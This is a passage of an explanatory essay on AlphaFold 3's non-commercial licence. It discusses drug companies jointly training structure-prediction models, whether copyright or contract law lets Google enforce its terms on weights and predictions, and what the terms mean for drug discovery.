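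The AISB companies would still have had reason to combine their archives if Google had made AlphaFold 3 free for everyone, though they might have started from a better model. When they began joint training, Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory works with them, told Apheris that the "key bottleneck is data". Drug companies had already trained models jointly in an earlier project, MELLODDY, which predicted the properties of drugs rather than structures. *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (2025) describes that project as a success on an industrial scale.

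The network has grown to nine companies. Four of them, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, are now training a second model to predict how strongly molecules bind. It will use measurements of binding strength and results from large screening experiments, as well as structures.

The members of each project own the weights it produces. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the companies had no plans to share their model with anyone else, according to Human Progress's *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. Their model is built on an open one, but neither academics nor small biotechs can use it. With AlphaFold 3, small biotechs can at least ask a university partner about the model.

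Woody Sherman of the OpenFold Consortium said he would like to extend the method beyond a few large companies. He told Dogum (2025), in *OpenFold3 Released*, that nobody can recover a company's data from a trained model, so improved models can safely be shared. That is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have found models that memorised individual training examples. Apheris says it tests its models against attacks that try to recover training data. A company with a very valuable unpublished molecule may still prefer to keep the weights among a few partners under contract.

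### Whether Google could enforce its terms

Copyright would give Google the strongest claim, because it binds even people who never agreed to a licence. But no court has settled whether copyright covers model weights.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that in most cases copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, at least in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual weights. The weights are also in effect a procedure for turning an input into a prediction, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

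A fairly good counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that make up a finished program, even though no person writes those by hand either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

Their reasoning applies at least as well to AlphaFold 3's predictions. A predicted structure is a list of atomic positions calculated by a program, and its only purpose is to match a natural fact.

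Other commentators take a similar view. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation describes a file of weights as "basically data". The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights*, which also discusses British, European and Indian law, finds that weights fit badly into existing categories. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it is based on the same article. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), for example, cites Henderson and Lemley on this point.

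#### Contract

Google's claims have a firmer basis in contract law, because people who applied for the AlphaFold 3 weights would struggle to deny that they agreed to the terms.

An American court might still refuse to enforce the contract. Federal copyright law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a rule known as preemption. If Congress left something free for all to copy, a company may not be able to use a contract to restrict copying. Courts disagree about how far preemption extends.

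The most helpful precedent for Google is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, from 1996. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under terms that forbade commercial use, and a federal appeals court held that copyright law didn't override them. Those terms closely resemble non-commercial terms on a file of model weights.

A California judge took a different approach in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. The social media company X tried to use its terms of service to stop Bright Data from copying public posts, which X didn't own. The judge objected that X was creating a "private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on millions of people. He distinguished such terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Google's terms for AlphaFold 3 fall between the two, because Google approves applicants individually but doesn't negotiate.

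Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat licence clauses differently, and they give a non-commercial clause a reasonable chance of being enforced because it resembles a demand that businesses pay, and courts usually enforce promises to pay. However, they add that a developer who wanted payment could ask for it, whereas a non-commercial clause excludes competitors at any price. That weakens Google's position on AlphaFold 3, since Google offers companies no paid licence.

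The ban on training similar models is more vulnerable. Henderson and Lemley consider restrictions on competition the most likely to fail. One of their main authorities is a 2022 case in which the lyrics website Genius tried to enforce its terms against Google, which had copied lyrics Genius didn't own. Genius lost. To enforce its own ban on distillation in the same courts, Google would have to explain why its terms should be enforced when Genius's weren't.

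#### People who never accepted the terms

Contracts bind only the parties that agree to them. If a university scientist leaked the weights and a biotech company used them, Google would have a clear claim against the scientist, whom it could trace through the identifier in the file. Its claim against the company would be much weaker if copyright doesn't cover the weights. Trade secret law might help Google if the company knew where the file came from.

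A chemist who downloads a predicted structure from a journal's website hasn't accepted any terms. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with a piece of software and are shown to each new user, but that chatbot companies attach no such terms to their outputs. Google tries to do this for AlphaFold 3 by requiring scientists to tell readers that its output terms apply. Google is therefore better placed than a chatbot company to enforce its terms, though a notice in a paper's supplement is much weaker evidence of agreement than a signed form.

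Google would have more trouble enforcing its terms on predictions that someone describes in words or shows in a figure. A reader who learns from a paper that a drug touches a certain amino acid has learned a fact, or at least a hypothesis. A court seems unlikely to stop a company from testing it in the laboratory.

#### Why companies comply anyway

As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Developers had only suspended some users' accounts. No lawsuit over a scientific model's terms appears to have become public either, although a dispute that ended with a lawyer's letter would leave no public record.

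Google would also struggle to prove its losses, because it sells no licence whose price a court could use as a guide. It may not even want a ruling that such terms are enforceable. AI companies collect a lot of training data from websites whose terms forbid it, so the ruling could cost Google more than AlphaFold 3 is worth to it.

A biotech would still be unwise to rely on any of this. Its value lies in a few molecules, and a company looking to invest in it or buy it will ask whether anyone else could claim them. Even a weak claim by Google could delay a deal. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the licence as the first legal issue to examine in an open-weight model, ahead of copyright. Because Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 are free, hardly any company has a reason to test Google's terms in court.

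### Whether the terms reduce drug discovery

The available evidence suggests that non-commercial terms have mainly changed which model companies use. Companies had a usable substitute for many ligand problems within six months, and the open models' remaining disadvantage on these problems is fairly small. A slightly worse prediction often leads to a few extra experiments rather than the failure of the whole project.

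AlphaFold 3's non-commercial terms probably hurt some companies, especially small biotechs before Boltz-1 was released and companies that design antibodies. Joint projects between universities and companies had to avoid AlphaFold 3, which was then the best model. Google could have prevented this harm without hurting the academics who already had access, though doing so might have hurt Isomorphic.

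The restrictions may also have helped large companies relative to small ones. Large companies would have had an advantage under any licence, though, because they can tune an open model on thousands of private structures, while a biotech with one target has only a few.

This assessment is tentative, because it relies on benchmark scores and vendors' announcements. A drug usually takes many years to reach patients, so a loss that began in 2024 wouldn't yet show up in the number of approved medicines. The evidence from structure prediction also may not apply to AlphaGenome, because companies may have fewer good substitutes for it. Better answers would need data that mostly isn't public:

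- **Accuracy on private structures.** Somebody would have to run AlphaFold 3 and the open models on the same unpublished structures from drug companies. Google could permit this for a single study. Drug companies already test open models on such data but rarely publish the results, according to Understanding AI.
- **Progress of real projects.** Companies know how long each project took to find a promising molecule, how many compounds they tested and which model they used. Comparing similar projects from before and after November 2024 would show whether the wait for an open model slowed them down.
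- **Abandoned collaborations.** Universities could count the joint projects that they changed or dropped because of the terms. Google could publish how many applications for the weights it has refused, and why.
- **The effect of an earlier change.** If companies' patents and papers began to cite AlphaFold 2 much more often once DeepMind let companies use its weights, and academics' papers did not, the restriction had probably been holding companies back. Researchers could do this study now, with public records.
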